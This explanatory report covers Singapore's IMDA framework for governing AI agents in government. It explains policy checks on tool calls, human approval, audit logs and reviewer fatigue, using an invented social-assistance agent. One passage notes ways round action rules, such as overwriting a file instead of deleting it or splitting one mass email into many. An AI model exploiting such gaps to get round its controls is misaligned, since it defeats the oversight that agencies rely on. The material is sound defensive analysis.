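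If an agent starts sending the same reminder to a whole department every hour, the IT team can look up which officer to call in the register, as long as somebody updated the entry when the last owner changed jobs. The register doesn't stop the reminders, and it doesn't cover agents that nobody registered. If officers have to fill in a form, some will forget. IMDA recommends that one central system issue every agent's identity and permissions. An unregistered agent would then have no account to work with. GovTech does not appear to have said whether its register will work this way.

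### How a rule on actions works

An agent's tool call for an email contains the recipients, the subject and the text. Before the email tool runs, a separate program compares the call with the rules. It then allows the call, refuses it or holds it until a person decides. India's ClawGlove checks agents' actions against a policy file in much the same way. With an invented cap of 20 recipients, an agent that handles the minutes of meetings might get these results:

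| Tool call | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Email the minutes to six colleagues | Up to 20 recipients inside the government | Allowed |
| Email them to a contractor as well | No outside recipients | Refused |
| Email them to 200 colleagues | More than 20 recipients needs approval | Sent to an officer |
| Delete last year's minutes | No deletion | Refused |

Sentinel's filters estimate whether a text is harmful, while the program that enforces a rule only checks facts in the call, such as whether an address belongs to the government. It gives the same answer every time, however persuasive the email is. But the rule is only a rough guide to harm, because it blocks a harmless email to a contractor and allows an insulting one to a colleague. The AI Assistant Desk therefore also checks language.

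IMDA recommends the same division of labour, preferring fixed rules for higher-risk actions and model-based safeguards where a harm is hard to define, as with offensive content. It also prefers fixed rules to prompt instructions, which an agent can fail to follow.

A rule covers only the actions its author thought of. An agent barred from deleting a file might still overwrite it with an empty one. A cap on recipients per email doesn't stop an agent from sending 200 separate emails, so it needs to be combined with a limit on emails per hour. The program must also check every route to the outside world, including shared folders and calendar invitations.

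### An agent that answers residents about social assistance

An agency might want an agent to draft and send replies to people who have applied for financial help. The ban on outside recipients would block every reply the agent tried to send, because applicants are outside the government. The agency could have an officer send each draft, or it could replace the ban with a narrower rule. Under such a rule, the agent could read only the case it is working on, email only the address in that case file, and delete nothing.

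The invented scheme helps households with a monthly income of up to S$800 per person. A mother applies for her household of four, which qualifies because its income is S$3,000 a month, or S$750 per person. The agent overlooks her newborn, divides by three to get S$1,000, and writes her a polite refusal. The program allows the email because it has one recipient and the right address, and the language check finds nothing offensive.

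| Error | What the safeguards do |
|---|---|
| The agent sends the reply to another applicant | The rule on addresses stops it |
| The agent copies in 300 applicants | The rule on addresses stops it |
| The agent tries to open a neighbour's case file | The limit on access stops it |
| The agent tries to delete the application | The ban on deletion stops it |
| The agent insults the applicant | The language check may catch it |
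| The agent refuses a family that qualifies | Nothing stops it |
| The agent gives the wrong deadline for an appeal | Nothing stops it |
| The agent writes to an old address that is still in the file | Nothing stops it |

The rules prevent information from being sent to the wrong place, but other errors could still cost a family money it needs for food.

Google, GovTech, IMDA and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency have tested agents that help people apply for social assistance schemes. They checked whether the agents left out personal details that the application didn't need. IMDA reports that the agent included such details in "a significant number of cases", but gives no rate. The agent's written reasoning showed that it sometimes considered the details relevant, or assumed that it had to pass on everything it had received. A rule on who may receive data can't prevent this, because the agent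 sends the unnecessary details to the correct office.

The agency can prevent some of these errors by giving the agent less to do and less to read. An ordinary program could calculate the income per person from the case file and block any email that contradicts that figure. This check would catch the missing baby if the file lists her. The agency could also withhold details that a reply doesn't need. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's case studies, keeps salaries and bank details from its payroll agent, which gets only reference codes and the reasons for any flags.

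### What Singapore's framework recommends

IMDA published the framework in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Government agencies, however, must apply suitable safeguards and human oversight when they use AI, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information told parliament in August (MDDI, 2026). In October the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026).

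IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data that its task requires, preferably for a limited time. An officer should not be able to give an agent more access than the officer has. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Records should show whether the agent acted for itself or for a particular user, so that if five officers share the social assistance agent, the agency can tell whose request led to the wrong refusal.

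IMDA recommends human approval for several kinds of action:

- High-stakes actions, such as changing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare.
- Irreversible actions, such as paying money, sending communications or permanently deleting data.
- Unusual actions, such as opening a database that the agent's work doesn't involve.
- Anything else that the user wants to approve, such as purchases above a certain price.

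The request for approval should be short and make the risk clear. In the example, the officer needs to see the agent's calculation next to the list of household members, as well as the refusal email. The email alone looks fine, but comparing the calculation with the list makes it easy to see that the calculation leaves out the baby.

IMDA recommends keeping a log that nobody can delete, setting alerts, and deciding in advance what each alert should trigger. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one should pause the agent. An alert for repeated tool calls would flag an agent that opens 40 case files in a minute, but not one that miscounts the members of a family. The agency could find such errors by watching the results. For example, if refusals rise from 20% to 35% of replies after a change of model, staff should read a sample of the replies.

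IMDA also recommends testing the safeguards before launch, for example by attempting forbidden actions to see whether the software blocks them. IMDA's guide for testing agents, announced in October, covers the tools agents use, the data they access and the decisions they make, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026). For the social assistance agent, the decisions need the most testing because the rules don't check them.

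### The cost of asking a person

A real caseload shows roughly how much work approvals could create. When Singaporeans change the household details that the government uses for means tests, an officer often has to contact them for documents. GovTech counts 7,794 such cases in the 2025 financial year, which 30 officers handled manually, and expects the number to triple. If an agent wrote three emails per case and an officer spent five minutes checking each one, the checks would take about 1,950 hours a year, or 65 hours per officer. With three times as many cases, they would take 195 hours per officer, or nearly five working weeks.

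Residents also have to wait, because a reply the agent writes in seconds on Friday evening may stay in a queue until Monday. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when no supervisor is available. That is sensible for a payment to a stranger, but the delay can also harm a family waiting for help.

The more serious problem is that reviewers stop reading, because people tend to trust a system that has usually been right and they tire of constant requests. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are wrong. A careful officer who catches 90% of them lets two through, while a tired one who catches 30% lets 14 through. Both approve nearly all the replies, and the agency's records show a human check on every one. MDDI (2026) told parliament in May that officers remain responsible for the replies they draft, even with help from AI.

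IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action, and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate can be a sign of rubber-stamping, but it is hard to interpret when errors are rare. If neither officer rejects correct replies, the careful one rejects 1.8% and the tired one 0.6%. In a batch of 100 replies, that is about two rejections against one or none, a difference that could easily be chance. A low rate could also mean that the agent has improved. Very short response times are better evidence of rubber-stamping, since nobody can check a family's income in three seconds.

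A more direct test would be to mix in some drafts with deliberate errors and make sure they never go out. Of 30 such drafts, the careful officer should catch about 27 and the tired one about 9.

Asking people for approval less often also helps. Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, sorts requests to its IT department by how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's solution. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

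The social assistance agency could do the same by sending reminders about missing documents automatically and having officers approve every email that contains a decision. If one email in three contains a decision, checking would fall from 65 hours per officer to about 22. MDDI (2026) said in May that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and IMDA counts sending communications as irreversible. Taken literally, this advice would require officers to review every reminder too. But a second email can correct a mistaken reminder, and officers with fewer emails to approve are more likely to read the refusals properly.

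GovTech found another way to reduce approvals when it introduced coding agents for its own staff. Developers can run the agent in an isolation sandbox, where it may carry out some commands without asking each time. This works for code, but a sandbox can't limit the damage from an email that has already reached a resident. The closest equivalent would be to hold routine emails for an hour so that an officer could cancel them, but someone would still have to check the queue.
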